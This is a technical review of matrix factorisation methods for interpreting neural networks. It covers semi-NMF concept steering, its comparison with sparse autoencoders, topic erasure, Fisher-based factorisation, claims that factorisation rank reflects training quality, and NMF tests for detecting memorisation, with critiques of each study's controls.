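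The data set consists of only 200 sentences, which the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, ten for each. Shafran and colleagues factorised several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small with k, the number of patterns, from 100 to 400. This is far smaller than the number of units in a layer, so the method in this form finds a short list of prominent groups rather than separating everything the layer holds in superposition.

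### From labels to steering

To label a pattern, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens with the largest entries in the pattern's row of F, along with their context, and asked what the tokens had in common. One pattern in Llama responded to forms of the word "resonate", a second to enacting or establishing something (curfews, a code, a framework), and a third to historical records such as stone carvings and archives.

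They then tested each label on new text. For every pattern they generated five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and found the token in each sentence whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to the pattern. The detection score is

S = log (average over fitting sentences / average over neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, S is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. More than three quarters of the patterns had positive scores. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.62 in the last layer. A score of 0.48 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, so many labels in that layer separate the two kinds of sentence weakly.

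Scores usually improved with more patterns, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell. Shafran and colleagues think this may happen when there are more patterns than meaningful concepts in a layer.

The second test was steering, because a pattern that detects a concept may not influence the output. Multiplying a pattern by W_V gives the direction in which it pushes the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the opening "I think that" and amplified this direction or its opposite while the model wrote. They used seven strengths, each set to change the model's predictions by a fixed amount, and generated eight continuations for each combination of direction and strength, or 112 per pattern. GPT-4o-mini gave the continuations two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well they expressed the concept and one for fluency. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either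 is low, and the score from the best setting was used for each pattern.

There were three baselines:

- Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, large public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), from which the test drew 100 patterns at random for each layer;
- small SAEs with 100 patterns each, trained on the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF;
- difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages activations over 72 sentences with a concept and 72 without it, and takes the difference as the concept's direction.

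Semi-NMF detected concepts about as well as the large SAEs and better than the small ones. On steering, Shafran and colleagues report that it beat both kinds of SAE at every layer and often matched or beat difference-in-means. They suggest that difference-in-means picks up unrelated content that happens to appear in the same sentences as the concept.

The steering was weak in absolute terms. Semi-NMF's average combined scores at five layers of Llama were 0.10, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.31, out of a possible 2. The test is also easier at later layers, because Shafran and colleagues based the labels there on the words whose scores the pattern directly raises or lowers most. It therefore partly checks whether a pattern that raises certain words' scores makes the model write about them. The researchers labelled SAE patterns the same way, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't make a high score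 more meaningful.

The data may also favour semi-NMF. Its patterns come from clean sentences about single concepts, while the large SAEs learned from general text, so their patterns may be harder to describe in a phrase. The small SAEs were trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF, but they trained badly. With a weak sparsity penalty, nearly every pattern was active all the time, and with a strong one, many were never active. A search over 252 training runs did not fix this. Semi-NMF therefore has an advantage when data are scarce, but this comparison hardly tests what SAEs can do with enough data.

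GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, labelled the patterns and judged the steered text, so its biases could affect the whole evaluation. Shafran and colleagues compared 50 of its ratings with people's and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which supports only the judging.

They also describe keeping 1% of the units as the best setting on both tests, but their results support this only for steering, where 1% scored highest at all five layers. On detection, 10% did better than 1% at four of six layers. All these differences are small compared with the spread between patterns.

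### Units that related patterns share

Both patterns in the original toy example use unit 2, and each also has a unit of its own. Shafran and colleagues found the same arrangement in the seven patterns for the days of the week, which shared many of their strongest units but also had units of their own. Saturday and Sunday shared more units with each other than with the other five days. Patterns chosen at random overlapped very little with any of the seven.

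The researchers amplified the shared units in GPT-2 Large and recorded the change in the model's raw scores for each day's name. All seven scores rose, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own units raised that day's score by 0.5 (Tuesday) to 4.5 (Thursday) and lowered all the others, except that Thursday's units raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday by 0.7. The model seems to build "Tuesday" from a general signal for days plus a correction that suppresses the other days. If that correction relied on negative activations, plain NMF could not have found it.

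This is one explanation for why single units are hard to label. A unit in the shared group is active for all seven days, and a unit in several such groups will seem to respond to unrelated things.

Shafran and colleagues extended the idea by factorising O itself, with fewer patterns each time (400, then 200, 100 and 50), and then adjusting all the factors together. Patterns for single days merged into patterns for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. In SAEs, by contrast, a pattern in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Shafran and colleagues argue that this splitting may reflect how the model combines units and need not be a side effect of SAE training.

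They tested the hierarchy more widely on 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For each broad pattern, they took the ten words that each of its narrower patterns promoted most and counted how many were among the 50 that the broad pattern promoted most. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for narrower patterns chosen at random.

They conclude that the hierarchy exists in the layer itself and is not an artefact of the factorisation. The random baseline is too easy to beat to support that conclusion. The second factorisation computes each broad pattern as a weighted combination of narrower ones, so amplifying the broad pattern should promote many of the same words as they do, whatever the narrower patterns are. A stricter control would combine narrower patterns at random and measure how many of the words they promote are also promoted by the combination.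 The weekday experiment is better evidence, because the shared and separate units had clearly different effects.

### Semi-NMF beside sparse autoencoders

In theory, semi-NMF and SAEs are similar. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies SAEs through a dictionary-learning problem with unrestricted patterns and non-negative strengths. This problem is semi-NMF with an added offset and a penalty that favours sparse strengths. In practice, Shafran and colleagues make the patterns sparse, whereas an SAE makes the strengths sparse.

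Semi-NMF and SAEs differ far more in the scale at which they have been used. Shafran and colleagues used at most 873 sentences and 500 patterns, whereas the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared had tens of thousands of patterns and were trained on billions of tokens. An SAE learns from small batches, while this form of semi-NMF updates a whole matrix at once. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but that few systematic large-scale comparisons exist so far. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so it is unlikely to be biased against semi-NMF.

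SAEs are probably also better at reconstruction. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a variant called MP-SAE explained 98% of the variance in GPT-2 Small's activations with 32 patterns active per token, although about a fifth of the patterns in its dictionary were duplicates. This fits the earlier comparison on the image model DINOv2, in which semi-NMF explained much less of the variance than a TopK SAE. But close reconstruction does not show that the patterns are real. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that, without known true features, nobody can check whether an SAE has found features or only directions that are convenient for reconstruction.

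SAEs have done less well in evaluations of causal effect. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well methods detect given concepts and steer a model towards them. According to Barez and colleagues, simple supervised methods did better than SAEs on AxBench. PCA did worse than SAEs on AxBench, but in another 2025 benchmark it sometimes located the relevant information better than SAEs did.

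One reply is that such a benchmark starts from a fixed list of concepts. A supervised method learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples, whereas an SAE may have no pattern that matches. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues adapted the AxBench procedure to score each unsupervised pattern against its own label. Barez and colleagues defend SAEs on similar grounds, arguing that they remain preferable for exploration because supervised methods cannot discover concepts that nobody has named. This is a fair defence of using SAEs to look for unexpected concepts, but it gives no reason to prefer them when an analyst already knows the concept and has labelled examples.

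Exploration may not require a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns whose strengths are statistically independent of each other. Early studies found that ICA gave no gain in interpretability over SAEs. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Liu and Han found that ICA performed about as well as SAEs. Liu and Han attribute the earlier results to implementations poorly suited to the scale of neural networks. Barez and colleagues also cite comparisons in which the main advantage of SAEs over classical dictionary learning was speed, while the classical methods sometimes produced better dictionaries.

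### A test by erasing knowledge

Another causal test is to remove a topic from a model and see what it can still answer. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) did this for 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. It used semi-NMF to find each topic's patterns in MLP activations, then removed those directions from the weights. The team overlaps with the original one, so this is not an independent replication, but the result was unfavourable to their own method.

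They compared it with CRISP and RMU. CRISP finds the topic's SAE patterns and retrains the model to suppress them. RMU uses no patterns and pushes the model's representations of the topic towards random vectors. The table gives the model's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. A good method leaves the model with low accuracy on the erased topic and high accuracy on similar topics.

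| Method | Gemma 2 2B, erased | Gemma 2 2B, similar | Llama 3.1 8B, erased | Llama 3.1 8B, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| Semi-NMF with embedding edit | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP with embedding edit | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |

Semi-NMF on its own erased less than CRISP and did slightly more damage to similar topics. CRISP also retrains the model, so the gap does not come from the patterns alone. On Llama, the method that used no patterns erased the most.

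The embedding edit in the last two rows is a second use of factorisation. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a token enters the model. Suslik and colleagues factorised the embeddings of tokens from several hundred sentences. They allowed both positive and negative strengths, but kept only the 1% of tokens where each pattern was strongest. They selected patterns that were much stronger in tokens from the topic than in neutral ones, had a language model check them, and subtracted their contribution from the embeddings of the topic's tokens. On Gemma, this edit alone reduced accuracy on the erased topic to 49.4%. Replacing the same embeddings with an average embedding gave 62.8%, and adding noise to them gave 62.2%, so the factorisation had found a part of the embeddings that mattered for the topic.

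Suslik and colleagues also retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the topic to see how much came back. With semi-NMF and the embedding edit together, Llama recovered to 35%, compared with 70–76% after earlier methods alone. Adding the embedding edit to CRISP and RMU also lowered their recovery figures by 31–33%, so the embedding edit, rather than semi-NMF on the MLP layers, probably accounts for much of the improvement.

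### Factorising sensitivity instead of activations

Activations record what a layer computed, including much that has no effect on the answer. In *NPEFF* (non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation), Matena and Raffel instead factorise a measure of how each parameter (a learned weight or offset) affects the model's prediction for one example.

For an input x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and let ∇ log p(y|x) be the list of slopes of its logarithm, one for each parameter. The Fisher information matrix of the example is

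I(x) = E[∇ log p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where the average is over answers drawn from the model's own predictions, so the true label plays no part. If we change the parameters by a small amount δ, the predictions change by about ½ δᵀ I(x) δ, measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.

A model with two weights might answer yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its Fisher matrix is p(1 − p) x xᵀ. For x = (2, 0) and p = 0.5, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0. Changing w₁ by 0.1 shifts the prediction by a KL divergence of about 0.005, and changing w₂ has no effect. If the model is 99% sure of its answer for the same x, the first entry drops to about 0.04. Fisher matrices therefore vary greatly in size between examples. In early runs, Matena and Raffel found patterns that described only outliers, probably because the outliers had large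 matrices, so they scale every example's matrix to the same size.

In the simpler version of NPEFF, each example contributes only the diagonal of its matrix. These entries are averages of squares, so they are never negative, and ordinary NMF applies even if the activations have both signs. The matrix again has one column per example, but its rows are parameters instead of units. The other version keeps the off-diagonal entries and approximates each example by

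I(x_i) ≈ Σ_j f_ji g_j g_jᵀ

where g_j is the j-th pattern, with one entry per parameter, and f_ji ≥ 0 is its strength in example i.

Matena and Raffel applied this version to two BERT models, one trained to detect duplicate questions and the other to detect whether one sentence follows from another. In the first, one of 256 patterns was strongest for pairs with the same question about different places, such as the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune. In the second, one of 512 was strongest where the second sentence adds an unsupported detail, such as that the boat some men are working on is a crab boat in Alaska. These patterns look more like steps in reaching an answer than topics. Activations from a single layer might have grouped the same examples by subject matter, such as hospitals or boats. The diagonal version, applied to a ResNet-50, found patterns that were more visual, including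 yellow vehicles and striped animals of any species.

Because each pattern is a list of parameters, an analyst can also intervene on it directly. Matena and Raffel shift the weights along g_j after removing its overlap with other patterns, except those very similar to it. This should change the predictions most for the examples with the largest f_ji, and Matena and Raffel report that the patterns do identify parameters that matter for their examples. For small shifts, this follows from the definition of I(x) if the factorisation fits well, so it is weak evidence that a person has labelled the pattern correctly. In a stronger test, the patterns corresponded to the steps of a known algorithm that the program TRACR had compiled into a small transformer.

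The method needs a lot of computation and storage. It takes roughly one backward pass (the computation of slopes used in training) for every possible answer to every example. BERT has about 110 million parameters, so with three possible answers the full representation of one example takes 330 million numbers, and 50,000 examples would take 16.5 trillion. Matena and Raffel therefore keep only the largest entries for each example and drop parameters that rarely appear among them. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they also ignore answers with a probability below 0.003. Their two BERT models choose between only two or three answers. A model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so it would need the same kind of cut-off at every token.

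## Factorisation rank and training quality

The number of patterns a factorisation needs may be informative regardless of what the patterns mean. In 2018 Saini and Papalexakis deliberately trained networks badly, applied their joint factorisation to these networks and found that the worse ones were easier to compress. If this held in general, an engineer could tell which of two networks was better without labelling any test images. Saini and Papalexakis call the work very preliminary, and their experiments do not rule out several other explanations.

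### Three ways to train a network badly

The main experiments use MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with about 60,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. The network has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 channels. Each layer slides 5 × 5 detectors over its input, keeps the largest value in each small block of positions and applies a ReLU. A final layer turns the result into scores for the ten digits. If the blocks are 2 × 2 and the images have no added border, the two layers have 1,440 and 320 units, which fits the axes of the published plots.

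Every network trained for one epoch, a single pass through its training images. Saini and Papalexakis then factorised the pixels and both layers over the test images, with k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. They compared the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

| Training images | Number, relative to the full set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the data | 25% | 83% |
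| 50% of the data | 50% | 89% |
| 75% of the data | 75% | 93% |
| All the data | 100% | 95% |
| Digit 0 only | about 10% | 9% |
| Digits 0–4 | about 50% | 50% |
| Digits 5–9 | about 50% | 47% |
| All ten digits | 100% | 93% |
| All ten digits, one class at a time | 100% | 9% |

The first experiment varied the amount of data, and less data gave a lower error at every k. The second varied which digits the networks were trained on, and networks trained on only some digits again had lower errors than the network trained on all ten.

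In the third experiment, Saini and Papalexakis trained the network on all the images of one digit before moving on to the next, starting with 9. Afterwards it recognised most of the 9s and almost none of the other digits. They do not report reconstruction errors for this network. They show how strongly each unit takes part in each of ten patterns, and conclude that most of the network is barely used. They do not show the same map for a well-trained network, in which many units might also be inactive. They also observe that the units active for 9 were active for 1 and 6, and that 0 activated different units from 3 and 8.

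The third result is odd, because a network that learns one class after another normally forgets the early ones and favours the last. In a later workshop paper, Saini and Papalexakis write that what appears to be the same network was trained only on the digit 9. If that is right, the third experiment is another case of the second.

### What the claim says

Saini and Papalexakis summarise their finding as "the poorer the training, the lower the rank". They infer the rank from the errors rather than computing it directly, reasoning that a network with a lower error at every k needs fewer patterns to reach any given error. The factorisation uses only the test images and their activations, so it needs no test labels. They add that this would be useful for comparing networks if the relationship proved accurate and universal.

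They explain this by arguing that the rank should grow with the complexity of what the network has learned. In the workshop paper, they argue that one pattern can describe a linear relationship and that more complex relationships need more patterns. The toy example contradicts the claim about linear relationships. Its layer is a linear function of the pixels, but the factorisation needs two patterns because the images contain two.

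To see whether the finding was specific to one small network, Saini and Papalexakis repeated the data-size experiment with AlexNet, a larger image classifier, modified for a different input size. They report that the result held on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and plot the errors for CIFAR-10. They do not report these networks' accuracies or how long they trained them. An earlier version of the paper, marked as work in progress, does not include this experiment.

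### Error depends on scale

RMSE is in the same units as the activations, so it can fall simply because the activations are smaller. In the toy example, the best single pattern leaves an RMSE of 1.09 and misses 27% of the squared activation. If we halve every activation, the RMSE drops to 0.55, but the pattern still misses 27% and an exact fit still takes two patterns.

A difference in scale can even reverse the order in which RMSE ranks two layers. Suppose another layer has three units, each with an activation of 1 for a different image, and no unit responds to the fourth image. This layer needs three patterns, and a single pattern misses 67% of its squared activation. But its RMSE with one pattern is 0.41, which makes it look more compressible than the toy layer.

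Training often enlarges activations, because the weights usually start small and the standard loss for classifiers keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises further above the others. A network that has trained for less time may therefore have smaller activations and a lower error at every k, whatever its rank. Saini and Papalexakis do not mention normalising the pixels or the activations, and do not explain how they average the error over the three matrices. The pixels are the same for every network, so halving the activations would reduce the total error by less than half. Scale alone could still produce the published order.

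Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018) had already noticed this problem in *Intriguing Properties of Learned Representations*. They trained classifiers with an extra penalty on the distance between a layer's activations and a low-rank approximation of them. A network could satisfy this penalty trivially if its activations, after adding an offset, were close to zero, so they added a second penalty to keep the activations large. They measured rank by the share of the sum of squared singular values that the first few account for, which does not depend on scale. For the toy layer, the first singular value accounts for 73%, and halving the activations does not change this.

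The singular-value plots of Saini and Papalexakis could distinguish differences in scale from differences in rank. If the first three singular values of a layer are 1,000, 100 and 10, halving the activations gives 500, 50 and 5. On the plots' logarithmic axis, this moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. A layer of lower rank would have a steeper curve, such as 1,000, 50 and 2.

Saini and Papalexakis report a clear difference between the curves, especially in the second layer, and take it as proof that poor networks use far fewer dimensions. But they do not distinguish a lower curve from a steeper one, and they give no scale-free figure such as the share used by Sanyal and colleagues. The plots support the claim only if the curves differ in steepness, which they do not establish in the text. The joint factorisation is also unnecessary for this purpose, since an SVD of one layer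 requires no choice of k and no random starting values.

### A quarter of the data is a quarter of an epoch

Training on a quarter of the data for one epoch also means a quarter as many weight updates, assuming the same batch size (which Saini and Papalexakis do not give). When the network sees each image only once, training on a random quarter of the images is practically the same as training on all of them and stopping a quarter of the way through. The first experiment therefore in effect compares four points in the first epoch of training, so it cannot separate the effects of too little data and too little training.

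The second experiment has the same problem. Leaving out five digits halves the number of updates, and training on zeros alone cuts it to about a tenth. Only the third experiment, as the original paper describes it, keeps the number of updates the same, and it is the one without reported errors.

The relationship between factorisation error and network quality may reverse over longer training. In their later workshop paper, Saini and Papalexakis tracked a VGG-11 whose learning rate changed at epochs 100 and 200. They report that the factorisation error followed the same trend as the test loss, and suggest using it to decide when to stop training or change the learning rate. Test loss falls as a network improves, so a better network would have a lower error here, the opposite of the first-epoch result. They do not discuss this difference. Activation scale might explain both results if activations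 grow early in training and later shrink, as they can when training penalises large weights. The VGG-11 plot is also labelled with a method, WCALS, that they do not explain, so its errors may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) also shows last-layer activations gradually becoming low-rank during training. It plots their singular values by epoch for several networks, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10. These networks were trained with a dropout rate of 60%, which randomly switched off more than half the units at each step. The overview links training with dropout to low rank, so the result may be weaker without it.

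### Fewer classes or worse training?

The test images in the second experiment include all ten digits, so a network trained on five of them can be right only about half the time. The accuracies of 50% and 47% are therefore close to the maximum, and it is misleading to call these two networks poorly trained. The network that saw only zeros could classify its training images perfectly by always answering 0. This takes very little change in the convolutional layers, so they may have stayed close to their random starting values.

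A narrower task could lower the rank by itself. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Sanyal and colleagues found that the activations after the last block had about ten large singular values, with a sharp drop after the tenth. If late layers use roughly one direction per class, their activations will have a lower rank in a network trained on five digits than in one trained on ten, even if both networks are well trained.

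Sanyal and colleagues also reduced the rank without changing the task. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10. With the low-rank penalty on one layer it scored 92.8%, and with the penalty on two layers 92%. They trained ResNet-50s on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 as well, and then fitted new classifiers to the activations:

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With low-rank penalty |
|---|---|---|
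| Share of squared singular values in the first 20 | 90% | 97% |
| Accuracy on the 20 superclasses | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| Accuracy on the 100 classes | 52% | 48% |

The network with the lower rank did better on the task it was trained on and worse on a finer-grained one. Both differences are small, but they suggest that a low rank can mean the network has discarded detail its task did not require.

Chance could also account for some of the differences between neighbouring conditions in the 2018 order, because Saini and Papalexakis do not report repeated runs. The full-data networks in their first two experiments have the same description, yet one scored 95% and the other 93%. That gap is as large as the one between the networks trained on 75% and 100% of the data.

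### Untrained and overfitted networks

An untrained network is the most poorly trained kind, so if the claim is right, it should have a very low rank. Saini and Papalexakis did not include one, but *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) offers something close. It measures the stable rank of 192 plain convolutional networks. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it does not depend on scale. For the toy layer, it is 52/37.7, or about 1.4.

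Most of the networks that reached a low loss had a stable rank of 1.5 or less. Eighteen networks stayed at a high rank, and all eighteen failed to train because their gradients vanished. Their average test loss was 2.64, which is worse than the 2.30 produced by giving ten classes equal probability. This pattern is the opposite of what the 2018 claim predicts.

A low rank is not a reliable sign of training quality either. The remaining networks had mostly low ranks but very different accuracies, and *Representations Have Trajectories* also links failure to activations that collapse to a rank of nearly one. It recommends using rank to supplement the loss and gradients. Stable rank also depends heavily on the largest singular value, so two layers with the same stable rank can need different numbers of patterns for a close fit. The comparison with the 2018 experiments is therefore only approximate.

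Some researchers still interpret low rank much as Saini and Papalexakis did. For example, *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024) treats a low activation rank as a possible sign that a network is not fully using its capacity.

The 2018 experiments also don't cover overfitting, perhaps the most common training failure, because a network trained on each image only once has little opportunity to memorise it. Collins's thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, reports that networks which memorise are harder to compress, so in that case worse training is associated with a higher rank.

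### Later work and missing controls

No independent replication of the 2018 claim appears to exist. In the later workshop paper, Saini and Papalexakis mention consistent results for AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but they give no figures for these networks apart from the VGG-11 plot. In their 2020 paper, they use the same model to find concepts and do not retest the claim. They contrast their method with work on the complexity of representations and say they do not comment on complexity. The 2022 version repeats this.

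In 2025 Saini and colleagues used a different method to compare ResNets that generalised well with ResNets trained on data in which half the labels were random. The two kinds of network had similar activations in most layers and differed markedly only in the last few. A joint factorisation that adds up errors over many layers could easily miss this difference. Saini and colleagues also tested networks whose units apply a ratio of polynomials instead of a ReLU. In these networks, they could not find meaningful differences between good and bad training with tools based on linear subspaces, which suggests that a rank measure might fail there too.

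A few changes to the original experiment would distinguish between the competing explanations. The simplest is to normalise each matrix before factorising it. If the order of the networks then disappears, it came from differences in scale between the matrices.

To control for training length, one could train a network on a quarter of the data for four epochs, which gives as many updates as one epoch on all of it. If this network still has a lower rank than the full-data network, the number of updates can't be the reason. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, one could train every network on 5,000 images, drawn from one, two, five or ten digits, and test each network on the digits it has seen. If the rank rose with the number of digits while accuracy stayed high, the rise would reflect the task and not the quality of training.

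The most direct test would keep the data, the classes and the number of updates fixed, and make training worse by changing something else, such as the learning rate. It should include an untrained network and one that has memorised random labels, with several random starts for each condition. The claim would gain support if ordering all these networks by a scale-free rank gave the same order as their test accuracy.

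Such a measure would also need some advantage over labelling a small test set. With 200 labelled digits, an engineer could almost always tell a network with 83% accuracy from one with 95%.

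## Detecting memorisation by compressing activations

In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) compressed a layer's activations with NMF, ran the rest of the network on the result and measured how much accuracy remained. They found that networks that had memorised more of their training data needed more patterns to keep their accuracy. Saini and Papalexakis did not cover memorisation in their joint-factorisation experiments.

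Edo Collins gives the intuition in his 2019 thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. To generalise, a network has to discard irrelevant differences between inputs, so similar inputs produce similar activations. A network that memorises needs the details that distinguish examples, so it cannot discard them as easily.

### When a ReLU layer is linear

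With weight matrix W, inputs in the columns of X and no offsets, a ReLU layer computes

A = max(W X, 0)

For each input, every unit is either on or off. The input's mask m has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. If every input in a batch has the same mask, we can replace the ReLU with that mask, so A = diag(m) W X and the layer is linear for that batch. If the masks differ, no single mask works for every input.

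For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and four units compute a, b, −b and −a before the ReLU. Four inputs then give these activations:

| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) | Input (−1, 1) | Input (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit −b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit −a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every activation is 0 or 1, so each column is also its input's mask, and all four masks differ. This is the matrix used earlier to show that singular values do not determine the non-negative rank.

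### Counting rectangles

Collins and his co-authors measure the complexity of a set of masks by its rectangle cover number. Let M be the matrix with a 1 wherever A is positive and a 0 elsewhere. A rectangle is a group of units and a group of inputs such that every one of the units is on for every one of the inputs. Its rows and columns need not be adjacent in M. The cover number is the smallest number of rectangles, which may overlap, needed to cover every 1 in M.

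If all inputs share a mask, one rectangle is enough. Collins and colleagues compare each rectangle to a switch that controls a group of units, and in the most complex case every unit needs its own switch. Their three example matrices have cover numbers of 1 (linear), 3 (approximately linear) and 8 (highly non-linear).

In the table above, each unit is on for two inputs, each input turns on two units, and no two units are on together for more than one input. A rectangle can therefore cover at most two of the eight 1s, so we need at least four rectangles. Using one rectangle for each of the four rows covers every 1, so the cover number is 4.

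The non-negative rank can never be smaller than the cover number. Suppose k non-negative patterns reproduce A exactly. Each pattern adds a positive amount wherever one of its units meets an input that contains it, and these places form a rectangle. Because the patterns cannot cancel, none of these rectangles can include a zero of A, and together they must cover every positive entry. Hence

cover number of M ≤ non-negative rank of A

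The non-negative rank of the example is therefore at least 4, and it is at most 4 because each unit could be a pattern by itself. The ordinary rank is only 3, since the last row equals the sum of the two middle rows minus the first. SVD therefore reproduces the matrix with three directions. PCA needs only two, because once we subtract each unit's average of 0.5, the last two rows are the negatives of the first two. We use NMF here because it is the only one of the three methods that needs as many patterns as there are switches.

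The inequality implies that the masks are simple when the non-negative rank is low, but they can also be simple when it is high. In the matrix [2 1; 1 2], both units are on for both inputs, so the cover number is 1 and the layer is linear for this batch, yet the non-negative rank is 2. The gap can be as large as we like. If a hundred units are all on for a hundred inputs, with activations of 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the cover number is still 1, but an exact fit takes a hundred patterns. A high rank may show only that the inputs are varied, although Collins and colleagues treat it as a sign of non-linearity.

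In his thesis, Collins also derives an upper bound on memorisation in terms of the non-negative rank. A low enough rank therefore rules out extensive memorisation, but a high rank does not show that it occurred.

### The compression test

Computing either number exactly is impractical for large matrices, and the masks are also fragile. If noise turns a zero in the table into 0.001, that unit counts as on. Collins and his co-authors therefore vary the number of patterns and observe the network's predictions:

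1. Run 50 images of one class through the trained network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Arrange them by position and factorise them with k non-negative patterns.
3. Replace A with O F and run the remaining layers on it.
4. Record how many of the images the network classifies correctly.
5. Repeat for a range of values of k and plot accuracy against k.

The area under this curve summarises the result. Suppose one network scores 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% with one to four patterns, and another scores 20%, 40%, 70% and 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives average heights of about 97% and 57%. The two networks are equally accurate with four patterns, but the first loses much less accuracy with fewer. The area depends on which values of k the analyst tries, so a comparison is fair only if the same values are used for both networks.

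Measuring accuracy instead of reconstruction error avoids much of the scale problem in the joint-factorisation experiments. If a whole layer changes scale and the next layer's weights compensate, O F scales by the same factor, so the predictions after compression stay the same. Collins and colleagues point out that measures based on small changes to the weights lack this property. Rescaling some units more than others can still affect the results, because it changes which errors NMF reduces first when k is small, even though the exact non-negative rank stays the same.

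Noisy labels can change the scale of activations, which would distort a raw reconstruction error. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson studied two-layer networks in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* and found that label noise at first slows the growth of the first layer's weights while largely preserving their directions.

### Why the test uses one class at a time

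A classifier has to keep different classes apart, so even a good one needs many patterns for a mixed batch, but it can treat all the images within a class alike. Collins and his co-authors therefore expected the deep layers of a good network to be nearly linear for a single class, and took greater nonlinearity as evidence of memorisation. In their comparisons, mixed batches did need more patterns than single-class batches.

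The analyst needs class labels to sort the images and score the predictions. Labelled training images are enough, so the test requires no held-out data. Unlike this test, the joint factorisation of Saini and Papalexakis works without labels.

Sorting by class also helps the network somewhat. With k = 1, every column of O F is a multiple of the same pattern. If the rest of the network averaged over positions and applied a linear classifier without offsets, it would give all 50 images the same answer. Accuracy for the class would be 100% if that answer was right, even if the network normally gets some of those images wrong, and 0% otherwise.

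This probably explains an odd result with VGG-19. When Collins and colleagues compressed its three deepest convolutional layers on single-class batches, accuracy rose above its ordinary level for small k and returned to that level as k increased. They call this a denoising effect. It can't be used to improve the classifier, because grouping new images into single-class batches would require already knowing their classes.

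### Networks trained on random labels

Collins et al. controlled how much a network memorises by replacing each training label, with probability p, with a random one, so p = 0 leaves the data unchanged and p = 1 makes every label random. A network can fit the random labels only by memorising them, because no general rule links them to the images. All the networks had enough capacity to reach 100% accuracy on their training data.

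The most detailed experiment used 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten for each of six values of p. Each network had 11 convolutional layers. The researchers compressed one layer at a time and averaged the results over ten batches, one per class.

Up to the sixth layer, the networks with p below 1 behaved alike. Collins and his co-authors think these layers extract general features. From there to the tenth layer, networks with more random labels had smaller areas under the curve, and they locate memorisation in these layers. In the eleventh layer, images of the same class came together just before the final classification.

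Networks with p = 1 did not fit this sequence. They went through the same process in earlier layers, so in a single layer they could look less affected than networks with fewer random labels. An analyst who compressed only that layer could rank the networks incorrectly.

The researchers then compressed the last three layers one after another in the same run. Each has 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, so 50 images give a matrix of 512 rows and 800 columns. NMF now separated the levels of randomisation clearly. PCA distinguished the levels less well, because it restored good accuracy with few directions even in networks that had memorised heavily. Random ablation, which sets randomly chosen channels to zero, also separated the networks, but less clearly than NMF. The NMF test was also sensitive to memorisation in networks trained on photographs of house numbers, pictures of clothing and recordings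 of city sounds.

It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from memorisation. Collins and colleagues do not say whether a "single-class" batch follows the true labels or the randomised ones. If p = 0.5 and the random labels come evenly from all ten classes, about 55% of dog photographs keep the label "dog". In a batch of 50 true dogs, the network has learned to give about 22 of them other labels. In a batch of 50 images labelled "dog", about 22 show something else. Either way the batch is mixed, and mixed batches need more patterns even in good networks. A better test would score batches made up only of images that kept their original labels.

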